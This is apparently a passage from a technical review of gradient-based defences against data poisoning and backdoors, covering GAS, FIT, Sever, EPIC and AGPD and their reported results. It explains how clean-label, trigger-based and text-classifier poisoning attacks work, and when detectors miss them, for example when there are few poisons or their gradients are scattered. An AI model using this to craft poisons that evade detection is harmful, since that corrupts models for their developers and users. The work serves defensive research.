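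One deliberately easy test combined 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and airplanes with 150 handwritten zeros from the MNIST digit dataset, all labelled "airplane". Networks trained only on the photographs misclassified handwritten zeros 47.5% of the time, close to chance. Networks trained on both sets always classified them as airplanes. The 150 inserted images were clearly responsible, so a good influence estimate should rank them as the top causes when a new zero is classified as an airplane.

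Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 networks and tried four existing influence estimates, including TracIn. None consistently ranked the inserted zeros among the five most influential training images. Influence functions, one of the four, ranked frogs highest, although frogs belong to the other class.

Together the zeros determine the prediction, but each has a tiny gradient because its training loss is low. The median loss on the zeros was usually several orders of magnitude smaller than the median loss on the photographs, and the ratio of the two groups' median gradient norms closely followed the losses. Zeros look nothing like frogs or airplanes and all resemble one another, so a network learns them quickly. Each zero also has 149 near-copies in the training data, and training on those lowers its loss before it next appears in a batch.

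Any score that multiplies gradients shrinks when one of them shrinks, so it ranks examples that the model predicts confidently as unimportant. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this error the low-loss penalty. They prove that with a single output and a loss such as the logistic loss, a lower loss always means a smaller derivative with respect to that output. With two classes, the derivative has size 1 − p = 1 − exp(−L), where p is the probability of the correct label and L is the loss. For small losses this is almost the same as L, so an example with a loss of 0.00001 has a derivative of size about 0.00001. With more classes, a lower loss usually means a smaller derivative, but not always.

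Hammoudeh and Lowd also found that gradient norm was a poor guide to which examples were poisons when they plotted the norms for two published attacks, a clean-label attack on images and a backdoor in speech recognition. In the speech data, many clean recordings had gradient norms well above the largest poison's. Any threshold low enough to catch even one poison would also have flagged all of those clean recordings.

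### From TracIn to GAS

Their correction starts from the TracIn sum. As in the proof behind GraNd, a small training step on one example z lowers the loss on a test input z′ by about η × g(z) · g(z′). In a batch of b examples, z's share of the effect is 1/b of that. Adding up every step that used z gives

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_t (η_t / b) × g_t(z) · g_t(z′)

A positive total means that training on z lowered the loss on z′. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the ideal version unrealistically assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time. Replaying every step of a real training run would also take too long. Pruthi and colleagues therefore compute the product at saved checkpoints for every training example, whether or not it was in a recent batch.

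Each dot product has three factors:

g_t(z) · g_t(z′) = ‖g_t(z)‖ × ‖g_t(z′)‖ × cosine similarity

The first factor creates the low-loss penalty and also inflates the scores of hard examples, whatever the test input. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats a warning from 2020 that outliers with very large gradients receive too much influence. Pruthi and colleagues saw this in a text classifier, where misclassified training examples appeared as strong influences on many different test inputs. They filtered out these examples before looking for a pattern.

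Hammoudeh and Lowd divide both gradients by their norms, which leaves only the cosine similarity:

GAS(z, z′) = Σ_t (η_t / b) × (g_t(z) / ‖g_t(z)‖) · (g_t(z′) / ‖g_t(z′)‖)

Gradient aggregated similarity (GAS) measures how closely the two gradients align at each checkpoint and sums the results, weighted by the learning rate.

An invented example illustrates the effect of the division. Suppose a poison's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the attacked test input's gradient at every checkpoint, while a hard clean image's gradient has a similarity of only 0.1. Suppose also that the model learns the poison and the attacked input quickly but never learns the hard image.

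| Checkpoint | Norm of test input | Norm of poison | Norm of hard image | Dot product for poison | Dot product for hard image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 10 | 12 | 90 | 12 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| Last | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.00009 | 0.01 |

At the last checkpoint, the hard image scores more than 100 times as high as the poison. With only the middle and last checkpoints, it would still score more than twice as high. Only the early checkpoint reverses the order, because it was saved before the model learned the poison. GAS ranks the poison first at all three checkpoints, and with equal learning rates its totals are 2.7 for the poison and 0.3 for the hard image.

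The table also suggests why the test input's norm needs dividing out. Otherwise, nearly the whole sum would come from early checkpoints, when the model is still unsure about the test input. The table may also explain why methods that use only the finished model did worst on the handwritten zeros, by up to a factor of ten.

In the experiment with the zeros, Hammoudeh and Lowd scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is traced as the threshold changes. This measure suits rare poisons better than the ordinary AUC because it falls sharply when clean examples rank near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 150 / 10,150, or 0.015. Dividing by the norms improved every estimate, by up to 25 times, and consistently put handwritten zeros in the top five, with GAS doing best by a wide margin.

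A few small layers can also dominate a whole-model norm. In two image backdoor attacks, the first and last layers of the network had only 0.04% of the parameters but supplied more than half of the attacked input's gradient norm, and which of the two layers dominated depended on the attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also tested a version called GAS-L, which divides each layer's gradient by its own norm. Detectors that use only the last-layer gradient may miss an attack whose effect is strongest in the first layer.

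When training uses one example at a time, the ideal TracIn influences on a test input add up to the total fall in its loss. GAS divides by the norms, so its scores don't add up to a meaningful total. They can rank examples but can't measure how much each one contributed. Hammoudeh and Lowd also stress that large gradients do have large effects on a model. They object that existing estimates depend on little besides gradient size.

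### Results on four attacks

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested GAS on four published attacks. In the speech backdoor, a short burst of noise at the start of a recording makes the model classify a spoken digit as the next one up. The image backdoor changes a few pixels or adds faint noise to CIFAR-10 images. The text attack rewrites training sentences so that a RoBERTa sentiment classifier misclassifies one chosen film review. The image poisoning attack alters correctly labelled images so that they surround a single target image in the network's feature space.

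For each attack, the method received an input that the attacker had targeted. It removed the training examples with unusually high GAS scores, retrained the model, and repeated this until the model no longer gave the attacker's answer on that input.

| Attack | Clean examples | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 3,000 | 98.4% | 0.07% (about 2) | 0.0 |
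| Image backdoor | 9,850 | 87.6% | 0.50% (about 49) | −0.1 |
| Text poisoning | 67,349 | 99.6% | 0.02% (about 13) | +0.2 |
| Image poisoning | 24,950 | 65.1% | 0.02% (about 5) | 0.0 |

These false positive rates are low enough to overcome the rarity of poisons. The text attack used 50 poisons, less than 0.1% of the data, yet about four in five of the removed sentences were poisons. Deep k-NN, a defence designed for this image poisoning attack, removed 4.3% of the clean data on average in its developers' tests. On this dataset, that would mean removing over 1,000 clean images to find 50 poisons.

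The attack success rate on the chosen input fell to zero in all four cases, but this is weak evidence that the method works, because it keeps removing data until the attack on that input fails. This stopping rule also limited recall in the image poisoning attack, where the method stopped after removing about two-thirds of the poisons because that was enough to restore the target's label. The effect on other inputs is better evidence. After cleaning based on a single triggered input, the speech backdoor's success rate over all triggered recordings fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

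### Finding the attacked input

GAS needs checkpoints saved during training, the training data, and the gradient of every training example at every checkpoint. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has neither the checkpoints nor the data, so in practice the method is for whoever trained the model. Using all the examples at each checkpoint also makes the scores steadier. In the handwritten-zeros experiment, the zeros' median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third epoch, so the step-by-step version of TracIn assigned far more influence to zeros that happened to come up early in that epoch.

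GAS also needs a test input to compare against, one that the attack affects. A defender who already has a suspicious prediction, such as a malicious file that passed a scanner, can start from that. Otherwise the defender must search for an affected input, and Hammoudeh and Lowd designed FIT (framework for identifying targets) to do this.

FIT relies on a difference between attacked and ordinary inputs. Many training examples each have a slight influence on an ordinary prediction. An attacked prediction has a small group of training examples with extremely high influence, because a few poisons had to produce it. The search works as follows:

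1. The defender chooses a set of inputs to check and computes the GAS score of every training example for each of them, using the model's own prediction as the label.
2. For each input, FIT subtracts the median score and divides by a measure of spread, which shows how far each training example stands out.
3. FIT takes the κ-th highest of these standardised scores, with κ usually set to 10, and ranks the inputs by it.
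4. The highest-ranked input becomes the suspected target, and the defender removes its most influential training examples and retrains as in the four tests.

A few extreme values barely affect the median and the measure of spread. The poisons would raise an ordinary mean and standard deviation, which would make their own scores stand out less. Because the method takes the tenth-highest score, a single odd training example can't make an innocent input look like a target. The comparison works better among inputs with the same predicted label, since the spread of influence scores differs between classes. For the large text model, Hammoudeh and Lowd sped up the search by ranking all the inputs with very few checkpoints, then using all the checkpoints only on the most suspicious inputs.

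In tests, FIT found the targets of both backdoors and of the text attack almost perfectly. The text attack had one target among 126 reviews. For image poisoning, with one target among 451 images, FIT ranked the true target first about three times in four. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried an adaptive attack built to lower GAS scores, but it made these results only slightly worse.

An attack with fewer than κ poisons is much harder for FIT to detect, and Hammoudeh and Lowd lowered κ to 2 for the image poisoning attack. If poisons make up roughly a tenth of the data, they are too common to stand out as outliers.

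The set of inputs to check must also contain a target. In the speech test, 10 of the 230 recordings carried a trigger, and in the image backdoor test, 35 of the 285 images did. A defender who runs FIT only on ordinary inputs will not find a backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger. The defender would have to run it on inputs collected while the model is in use, after the attacker has tried the trigger at least once.

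## What can the direction of a gradient show that its size cannot?

The direction of an example's gradient shows which way the example pushes the model. Comparing directions can reveal a group of examples that all push the same way, or a single example that pushes in a direction that no other example does, and norms alone can't show either. Hong and colleagues described an unusual direction as a second sign of poisoning, alongside a large norm, but they did not build a detector that uses it. Two other methods do use direction, with almost opposite assumptions. Sever flags examples whose gradients line up with one another, while EPIC flags examples whose gradients resemble few others in their class. Neither needs to know which input the attacker is targeting, whereas GAS has to compare every training example with an attacked input.

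### How Sever scores an example

Sever runs on top of an ordinary learning procedure, such as least squares or a support vector machine. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. Train the model on all the examples that remain.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the learned parameters, and subtract the average gradient from it.
3. Find the direction v along which these centred gradients vary most. If the centred gradients are the rows of a matrix, v is the matrix's top right singular vector.
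4. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, τ = ((g − ḡ) · v)², where g is the example's gradient and ḡ is the average.
5. Remove some of the examples with the highest scores and go back to step 1. Stop when a round removes nothing.

The score equals the squared length of the centred gradient times its squared cosine similarity with v, so an example whose centred gradient is perpendicular to v scores zero, however large that gradient is.

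The earlier batch has 90 mutually perpendicular clean gradients and 10 identical poison gradients, all of norm 1. If the poisons' shared direction is also perpendicular to every clean gradient, each poison gradient has a component of 1 along that direction, each clean gradient has 0, and the average is 0.1. The squared distance from the average is 0.9² = 0.81 for a poison gradient and 0.1² = 0.01 for a clean one. The direction of greatest variance tilts very slightly from the poisons' direction, away from the clean average, so the exact scores are about 0.82 and 0.01.

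Sever's score separates the two groups completely, which the norm could not do. The variance along v is 0.091, about nine times the variance along any perpendicular direction.

In the version of step 5 that the theory covers, Sever draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score and removes every example at or above it. An example with half the top score therefore has a 50% chance of being removed. In the batch above, Sever would remove exactly the ten poisons in almost 99% of draws. In the rest, the threshold would fall below 0.01 and Sever would remove the whole batch.

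### What Sever guarantees

The guarantee allows for a strong attacker, who inspects all the clean data and replaces any share ε of it with arbitrary examples. It rests on two main conditions, which must hold at every parameter setting the learner may reach:

- The clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction.
- The average gradient of the clean training examples lies within σ√ε of the gradient of the true loss, meaning the average loss over the whole population that the data come from.

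Under these conditions, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns parameters at which the true loss is nearly flat. The loss's gradient there has length at most γ plus a constant times σ√ε, where γ measures how exactly the underlying learner minimises its training loss. If the loss is convex, the model's true loss is also close to the best possible, because any flat point is then a global minimum.

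The limit σ√ε follows from a short calculation. If the poisons' average gradient is a distance D from the clean average, the poisons shift the overall average by εD and add ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between the two averages. When that extra variance is well above σ², the line becomes the direction of greatest variance and the poisons get high scores. Poisons therefore escape only if D is below roughly σ/√ε, which limits the shift to about σ√ε. With σ = 1 and 1% poisons, D can be up to about 10, and the overall average shifts by at most about 0.1.

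A filter based on size lets poisons shift the average gradient much further than Sever does. Suppose the clean gradients vary equally in each of d directions. Their typical distance from their average is σ√d, so a poison at that distance looks ordinary. One of the datasets below has 5,116 features, so √d is about 72. With 1% poisons, the attacker could shift the average by about 0.72σ, seven times as far as Sever would allow, without any poison having an unusually large gradient. The gap widens as models grow, because Sever's bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

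The guarantee covers the average loss on clean data, so it mainly protects against indiscriminate poisoning. A model with a backdoor, or one that misclassifies a single chosen image, can have an almost perfect average loss and so satisfy the guarantee.

### How Sever did in experiments

Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version in their experiments. It runs for a fixed number of rounds, and each round removes a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest scores. They tested it only on linear models. One was a ridge regression trained on 3,084 compounds to predict drug activity. The other was a support vector machine trained on 4,137 emails to detect spam.

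Most of the competing methods followed the same procedure with a different score: the loss, the gradient norm, the gradient's distance from the average gradient, or the input's distance from the average input. The comparison therefore tests direction against size. The other two baselines were no defence and RANSAC, which fits the model to many random subsets of the data and keeps the best fit.

| Task | Poisons added | Error with no poisons | Sever | Range of the baselines |
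|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug activity (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Spam (emails misclassified) | 1% | 3% | 7.34% | 13.43% to 20.48% |

The spam figures are worst cases over 96 variants of the attack. No single variant defeated all the baselines, so a simpler filter might have worked well against a weak variant.

In the drug experiment, most of the baselines did worse than removing nothing. They gave the poisons scores in the middle of the clean distribution, so the filters mostly deleted good data and the poisons gained influence. The attack suited Sever, though, because every poison was a copy of one artificial compound with a little random noise added, so the poisons' gradients must have been closely aligned. Sever's error stayed fairly small even though Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the attack to hurt Sever as much as possible.

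With 3% poisons in the spam data, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. The researchers traced this to 6 of the 48 attacks they examined. A support vector machine's loss and gradient are both zero on any example that it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. Some poisons met this condition after the first round of training, so they received low scores and stayed in the data. Once Sever had removed the other poisons, the retrained model misclassified these remaining poisons and their scores rose sharply. A third round of removal reduced the error on all six attacks to 7.4% or less.

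Sever uses the direction of gradients but doesn't normalise their size, so it penalises low-loss examples, as the influence estimates in the previous section do. GAS avoids this problem by normalising the gradients, whereas Sever addresses it by retraining the model and scoring the examples again.

The researchers also used the true share of poisoned examples, which a real defender does not know, to set how many examples Sever removed. In the regression task, Sever removed half that share in each of four rounds, so it discarded twice as many examples as the attacker had added.

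### When poisons don't dominate the variance

Sever's score works only if the poisons create the direction of greatest variance. Suppose that all gradients have a norm of about 1 and that the poisons sit at a distance of 1 from the clean average. The variance they add is then ε(1 − ε):

| Poisons | Share of the data | Variance they add |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 500 in 50,000 | 1% | 0.0099 |
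| 250 in 155 million | 0.00016% | 0.0000016 |

Real clean gradients aren't mutually perpendicular as they are in the small example. If they share one direction along which their variance is 0.05, poisons at this distance would have to make up more than 5% of the data to produce a larger variance. With fewer poisons, v points along that shared direction and Sever removes unusual clean examples.

Diakonikolas and colleagues name this as the main assumption behind the method. They note that real datasets commonly have a few directions of large variance, although these caused no trouble in the datasets they tested. Differences between classes are one source of such directions, because the prediction errors for opposite labels have opposite signs. For classification, they therefore centred the gradients and removed examples separately for each class, which improved the results.

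Poisons can also be too scattered for gradient direction to reveal them. If the ten poisons in the small batch had mutually perpendicular gradients like the clean examples, no direction would stand out and the scores would be meaningless. Scattering would weaken an indiscriminate attack, though, because the sum of the ten gradients would have length 3.2 instead of the 10 it would have if they were aligned.

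A targeted attacker needs less similarity between the poisons' gradients. Suppose each poison's gradient has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the direction the attacker needs, and is otherwise unrelated to the other poisons' gradients. Two poisons' gradients then have a cosine similarity of only 0.3² = 0.09. Ten of them still push the model 3 units in the attacker's direction, almost as far as ten perpendicular gradients would move it in total. EPIC is a defence against attacks of roughly this kind.

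### Why a targeted poison ends up isolated

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman introduced EPIC (effective poison identification) in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*. They consider an attacker who wants the model to give one chosen image, the target, a particular wrong label. The direct way would be to add the target to the training data with that label. A clean-label attacker can't do this, and can only alter the pixels of correctly labelled images by a small amount. For the attack to work, the altered images must have the same effect on training as the forbidden example would have had:

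gradient of the target with the wrong label ≈ average gradient of the poisons

The poisons' gradients have to keep matching the target's throughout training, because the parameters keep changing. Some attacks, such as gradient matching, optimise this match explicitly. Others make the poisons' feature vectors resemble the target's, which has a similar effect because the last-layer gradient is the prediction error times the feature vector.

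These experiments usually limit the change to each pixel to 8 steps on a scale of 255, and only some images can be altered enough within that limit to bring their gradient close to the target's. Yang and colleagues argue that the loss changes sharply close to some images, so a tiny alteration can move the gradient a long way, while near others the loss is smooth and the gradient barely moves.

To measure this, they searched sets of 500 CIFAR-10 poisons for the smallest subset that made the attack work. The attack succeeds with these "effective poisons" alone and fails with only the others. When a network trained from scratch, about 8% of the poisons, or roughly 40 images, were effective. In transfer learning, where only the last layer of a pretrained network trains, around 90% were effective. They attribute the difference to the number of dimensions, because a poison in transfer learning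 has to match the gradient of a single layer instead of the whole network.

Effective poisons become isolated because each begins as a different image. Each one's gradient moves from its own starting point towards the target's, and so away from its class, without joining the other poisons. The gradients of ineffective poisons move only part of the way, becoming more alike and forming larger clusters within their class. Yang and colleagues' measurements fit this account. The effective poisons grew more similar to the target during training, and they had drifted apart from one another before the attack began to work.

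Sever would be unlikely to catch such poisons, since forty scattered gradients among 50,000 add almost nothing to the variance in any one direction.

### Why high loss picks out the wrong images

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, dropping the images with the highest loss removed mostly clean ones. Dropping the images on which the model was least confident did no better, and neither rule eliminated the effective poisons.

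Their plots suggest the reason. The effective poisons lay inside their own class at some epochs, and inside the target's class or on the border at others. A poison inside its own class has a low loss, while many clean images that are hard to classify keep a high one. Yang and colleagues didn't rank images by gradient norm, but a norm threshold would probably have missed the same poisons.

### How EPIC removes isolated examples

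EPIC works during training. The defender first trains on all the data for 10 to 30 epochs, since isolation takes time to develop, and then repeats the following steps at a regular interval:

1. Within each class, choose a set of central examples, called medoids. The procedure is greedy: it starts with the example closest to all the others and keeps adding whichever example most reduces the total distance between the examples and their nearest medoid.
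2. Assign every example in the class to its nearest medoid.
3. Delete each medoid that has no followers.
4. Continue training on what is left.

EPIC can find outliers among central examples, or medoids, because it chooses them greedily. If five gradients lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line, the first medoid is 2. The second is 10, because adding it most reduces the total distance from the examples to their nearest medoid. The examples at 0, 1 and 3 are assigned to 2, but no other example is assigned to 10, so EPIC deletes 10.

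The number of medoids strongly affects how many examples EPIC deletes. With five medoids, every example in this small set would be its own medoid, and EPIC would delete them all. Yang and colleagues used between 10% and 30% of the data as medoids and named the versions EPIC-0.1, EPIC-0.2 and EPIC-0.3. EPIC deletes examples permanently, so the deletions accumulate over the rounds.

EPIC compares the derivative of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer, because full gradients would be too long to store. This derivative takes little more computation than the loss itself, and it depends on the example only through its prediction error p − e_y. All images in a class have the same label, so within a class EPIC in effect groups images by the probabilities the model assigns them.

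EPIC treats two images with identical probabilities as the same point, even when very different features give them different last-layer gradients. Its distance is Euclidean, so unlike cosine similarity it also mixes size with direction. EPIC's results are therefore evidence about an example's position relative to its class, and only partly about the direction of its gradient.

Yang and colleagues prove that training on the data EPIC keeps lowers the training loss almost as fast as training on all the data, provided that the deletions change the overall gradient only a little. The theorem limits how much EPIC harms learning, but not how many poisons survive.

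### EPIC's own results

The main test used gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned. Each version trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for 200 epochs.

| Defence | Attack success | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% | 1 h 18 min |
| EPIC-0.1 | 2.3% | 92.50% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC-0.2 | 1.0% | 89.71% | 1 h 35 min |
| EPIC-0.3 | 0.7% | 87.05% | 1 h 28 min |

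EPIC-0.3 is faster than EPIC-0.1 because it deletes more images and starts later, so shorter epochs make up for much of the time spent finding medoids. However, it misclassifies about 13% of test images, compared with 5% for the undefended network, and attacks succeed against it only slightly less often than against EPIC-0.1.

The closest competing defense was adversarial poisoning, which creates poisons during training so that the network learns to resist them. In a shorter 40-epoch run, it cut attack success to 1% with 90.67% accuracy but took 2 hours and 2 minutes. EPIC-0.1 took 22 minutes, with 2.7% attack success and 90.92% accuracy.

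EPIC did better still in transfer learning. It cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope, an attack that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, from 86% to 1%, and accuracy stayed at about 94.7%. EPIC was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack built on gradient matching. It cut that attack's success rate from 78.54% to 11.55%, and accuracy fell by about six percentage points.

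### Later tests of EPIC

Four later papers compare EPIC with a defence of their own, so their writers had little incentive to tune EPIC well. They are *Mendata* (2023), which alters untrusted images instead of deleting them; *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024); *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025); and *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026). All the rows below use CIFAR-10 except the one marked Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes.

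| Test | Attack and setting | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, EPIC | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mendata* | Gradient matching, from scratch | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 92.0% | 88.4% |
| Branch and colleagues | Gradient matching, from scratch | 44% | 10% | 94.8% | 85.1% |
| Han and colleagues | Gradient matching, from scratch | 75–100% | 5–10% | 94.9% | 88% |
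| Han and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope, from scratch, Tiny ImageNet | 30% | 30% | 61.5% | 55.7% |
| Han and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope, transfer learning, 50,000 images | 95–100% | 0–15% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| De Gaspari and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope, transfer learning, 500 images | 100% | 0% | 89.5% | 70–74% |
| Branch and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | 46% | 42% | 89.8% | 82.0% |

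EPIC reduced attack success in most of these tests, though usually by less than Yang and colleagues reported. The *Mendata* test comes closest to a replication. Five of its 20 attacks succeeded, whereas Yang and colleagues found that none of 20 did in a similar setting, at an accuracy of 89.07%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could be.

The figures from Branch and colleagues deserve less weight because their citation for EPIC leads to an unrelated paper about serving language models, so it is hard to tell which version they used or where the numbers came from.

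De Gaspari and colleagues attribute their sharp loss of accuracy to the choice of fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues, who reported no loss in transfer learning, fine-tuned on all of CIFAR-10, the same data that had trained the feature extractor. De Gaspari and colleagues followed the more common practice of fine-tuning on a small separate set, with 50 images per class, and the attacker had poisoned 14% of that set. The table gives accuracies for EPIC-0.1 and EPIC-0.2. With EPIC-0.3, accuracy was between 16% and 33%, compared with 10% for guessing. The likely cause is the one in the five-point example. In a class of 50 images, many ordinary images have no close neighbours, and repeated rounds delete them. An attack success rate of 0% is therefore not very informative when the model has lost most of its training data.

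Han and colleagues counted what EPIC removed, which the other three did not.

| Setting on CIFAR-10 | Images removed, of 50,000 | Poisons removed, of 500 | Share of clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | 9,190–9,290 | 374–481 | about 18% |
| From scratch | 19,405–20,174 | 57–60 | about 39–41% |

In transfer learning, EPIC removed most of the poisons, and losing 18% of the clean images did no harm because only the last layer was trained on them. When the model was trained from scratch, EPIC removed about 12% of the poisons. A clean image was more than three times as likely to be deleted as a poison, so EPIC detected poisons less well than deleting images at random would have.

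The low recall doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues. If only about 40 of the 500 poisons are effective and the rest form large clusters, a method that deletes isolated images should remove few poisons and still stop the attack. Han and colleagues didn't check whether the 57 to 60 deleted poisons were the effective ones, so their counts are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it.

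There is also reason to doubt the attack success figures in that experiment. Deep k-NN, a defence that flags images whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours, removed only about 205 of the 50,000 images under the weakest version of the attack, 19 of them poisons. Yet accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%, and attack success from 75% to 10%. Removing 0.4% of the images shouldn't lower accuracy by five points. The defended and undefended networks may have differed in something besides their training data, and that difference could also explain part of the improvement under EPIC.

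On Tiny ImageNet, Yang and colleagues reported that EPIC cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 40% to 0% over 10 poisoned datasets. But Han and colleagues found that the success rate stayed at 30% over 20 datasets, although EPIC deleted about 40% of the images, including 87 of the 250 poisons.

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman soon proposed another defence, which adds noise to the training images and deletes none of them. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) reports that this defence gave 1.48 points more accuracy than EPIC-0.1 against gradient matching, and took less time.

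EPIC's deletions would also be of little help in finding the poisons and tracing their source. In Han and colleagues' from-scratch runs, someone checking the deleted images would have had to look through more than 300 for each poison they found.

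## How well do gradient detectors find backdoors?

In tests by their own developers, the best gradient-based detectors found about 90% or more of backdoor poisons and flagged few clean examples. Of these, AGPD works on image classifiers, while GraCeFul and GradSentry filter data for fine-tuning language models. All three use a gradient's direction, or how evenly it spreads over several directions, rather than its size. The tests were fairly easy, because poisons usually made up 5% or 10% of the data and every poisoned answer in the language-model tests ended with the same sentence.

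### The gradient that AGPD uses

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced AGPD in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*. AGPD differentiates the score for the image's label (s_y in the last-layer formula) with respect to the activations, the numbers that a layer outputs for that image, instead of using the usual per-example gradient. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of activations for each channel, and AGPD averages the derivative over each grid to get one number per channel.

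AGPD differentiates the score instead of the loss, so the prediction error doesn't appear in its gradient. A network that has memorised its poisoned examples has tiny loss gradients on them, which caused the low-loss penalty in TracIn, but the derivative of the score doesn't shrink in the same way. AGPD also compares gradients only by angle, so their lengths have no effect.

This gradient would be useless at the final layer, where the score is s_y = W_y · h, because its derivative with respect to h is W_y, the same vector for every image with label y. At earlier layers, nonlinear steps lie between the activations and the score, so the gradient differs from image to image. Yuan and colleagues found that the signal tended to be strongest in the later middle layers.

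Gradients should help reveal a backdoor because a backdoored network gives the same label to a real airplane and to a frog with the trigger, and tends to produce similar activations for both. The two images look very different, so the network must compute those activations in different ways, and the gradients should point in different directions.

### How AGPD finds the target class and its poisons

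The defender first trains a network on the untrusted data, and also needs a few images of each class that are known to be clean. AGPD then looks for the class that the attacker has chosen as the backdoor's output:

1. For each class, take one clean image as the reference and compute the cosine similarity between its gradient and the gradient of every training image with that label.
2. Find the "far image", whose gradient makes the largest angle with the reference.
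3. Compute the spread of the class, ρ = √(average of (cos(image, reference) − cos(image, far image))²).
4. Subtract the median ρ of all the classes and divide by a robust measure of how much ρ varies between classes. If the result is above about 7.4, treat the class as a target.

AGPD does this at every convolutional layer and keeps the layer where one class stands out most.

Suppose the clean gradients in a class all point one way, the poisoned images' gradients all point another way, and the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.2. Each image's gradient then has a similarity of 1 with the gradient of either the reference or the far image and 0.2 with the other, so ρ is 0.8. If every pair of gradients in a class has a similarity of at least 0.95, ρ is at most 0.05.

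In the first class, ρ would be 0.8 whether the class held one poisoned image or a thousand. This is useful when poisoned images are rare, but a single odd clean image could raise ρ just as much. Clean classes still scored low in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

Once AGPD has found a target class, it gives each image in it a closeness score:

closeness = (1 − cos(image, far image)) / ((1 − cos(image, far image)) + (1 − cos(image, reference)))

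The score is 0 for the far image and 1 for the reference. A poison with a similarity of 0.99 to the far image and 0.2 to the reference scores 0.01 / 0.81, or about 0.012. AGPD removes every image that scores below 0.05, finds a new far image among the rest, and repeats until the class is empty. It then finds the stretch of rounds in which the distribution of scores changed least, and counts the images removed before that stretch as poisons. The early rounds remove mostly poisons. The scores then settle, and they shift again once AGPD begins to remove clean images.

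Searching inside one class also makes the poisons less rare. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisons are 0.5% of the training images but about 5% of a target class.

An all-to-all attack has no single target class. The trigger moves every image to the next class, so every class contains poisons and none stands out. AGPD then falls back on treating any class with ρ above 0.3 as a target.

### AGPD's results

Yuan and colleagues tested up to twelve attacks on each dataset. The triggers included a small patch, a faint cartoon overlay, a slight warp and patterns that differed from image to image. Poisoned images made up 10% of the data, or 5% in clean-label attacks, and the defender had ten clean images per class.

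| Dataset and network | Attacks | Average recall | Lowest recall | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 12 | 96.66% | 88.25% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 12 | 96.46% | 85.35% | 1.87% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 8 | 99.92% | 99.77% | 0.14% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 8 | 97.75% | 82.54% | 0.09% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 5 | 93.78% | 79.60% | 0.20% |
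| DTD (textures) | 5 | 99.61% | 98.58% | 1.43% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 3 | 98.20% | 94.62% | 0.35% |

At the rates in the first row, AGPD flags about 4,830 of the 5,000 poisons and 77 of the 45,000 clean images. After Yuan and colleagues retrained on the filtered CIFAR-10 data, the success rate of BadNets fell from 93.8% to 1.4%. The highest remaining success rate was 9.7%, for the Input-Aware attack, down from 98%. Accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points.

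The method lost some recall with fewer poisons. When 0.5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, or 250 images, recall was around 90% under most attacks, while two of the competing detectors found almost none of the poisons. Even 0.5% is a far larger share of the training data than Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor a language model.

Gradient detectors have a large advantage over other detectors on only some attacks. SCAn, which analyses activations, found an average of 73% of the poisons across the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks. It found none in three of them, the two all-to-all attacks and a clean-label attack called CTRL. On the other nine, its average recall was 97%, against 96% for AGPD. Gradients helped where poisoned and clean images had nearly the same activations, as in CTRL, or where the attack had no single target class.

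Baselines can also do badly because of the network they are tested on rather than the idea behind them. ASSET, a loss-based detector, found 3% of BadNets poisons on the network in the main comparison. It found 91% when Yuan and colleagues switched to the network that ASSET's developers recommended.

AGPD's results also depend on which clean images it uses and how many. Against BadNets, its recall averaged 93.2% over 30 random choices of clean images, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With one clean image per class, recall was above 90% for many attacks, but AGPD needed more images to bring the false positive rate close to zero.

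The choice of far image matters more. Yuan and colleagues built a weak backdoor by laying a faint picture over images that already belonged to the target class. At a strength of 0.3, the backdoor worked 88% of the time, and AGPD with a single far image found no poisons because the target class no longer stood out. A version that averaged over the 200 farthest images found 99.96% of the poisons and wrongly flagged 0.86% of the clean images. At a strength of 0.2, the backdoor worked 51% of the time. The 200-image version still found 99.5% of the poisons but wrongly flagged 11% of the clean images, about as many as a whole class contains.

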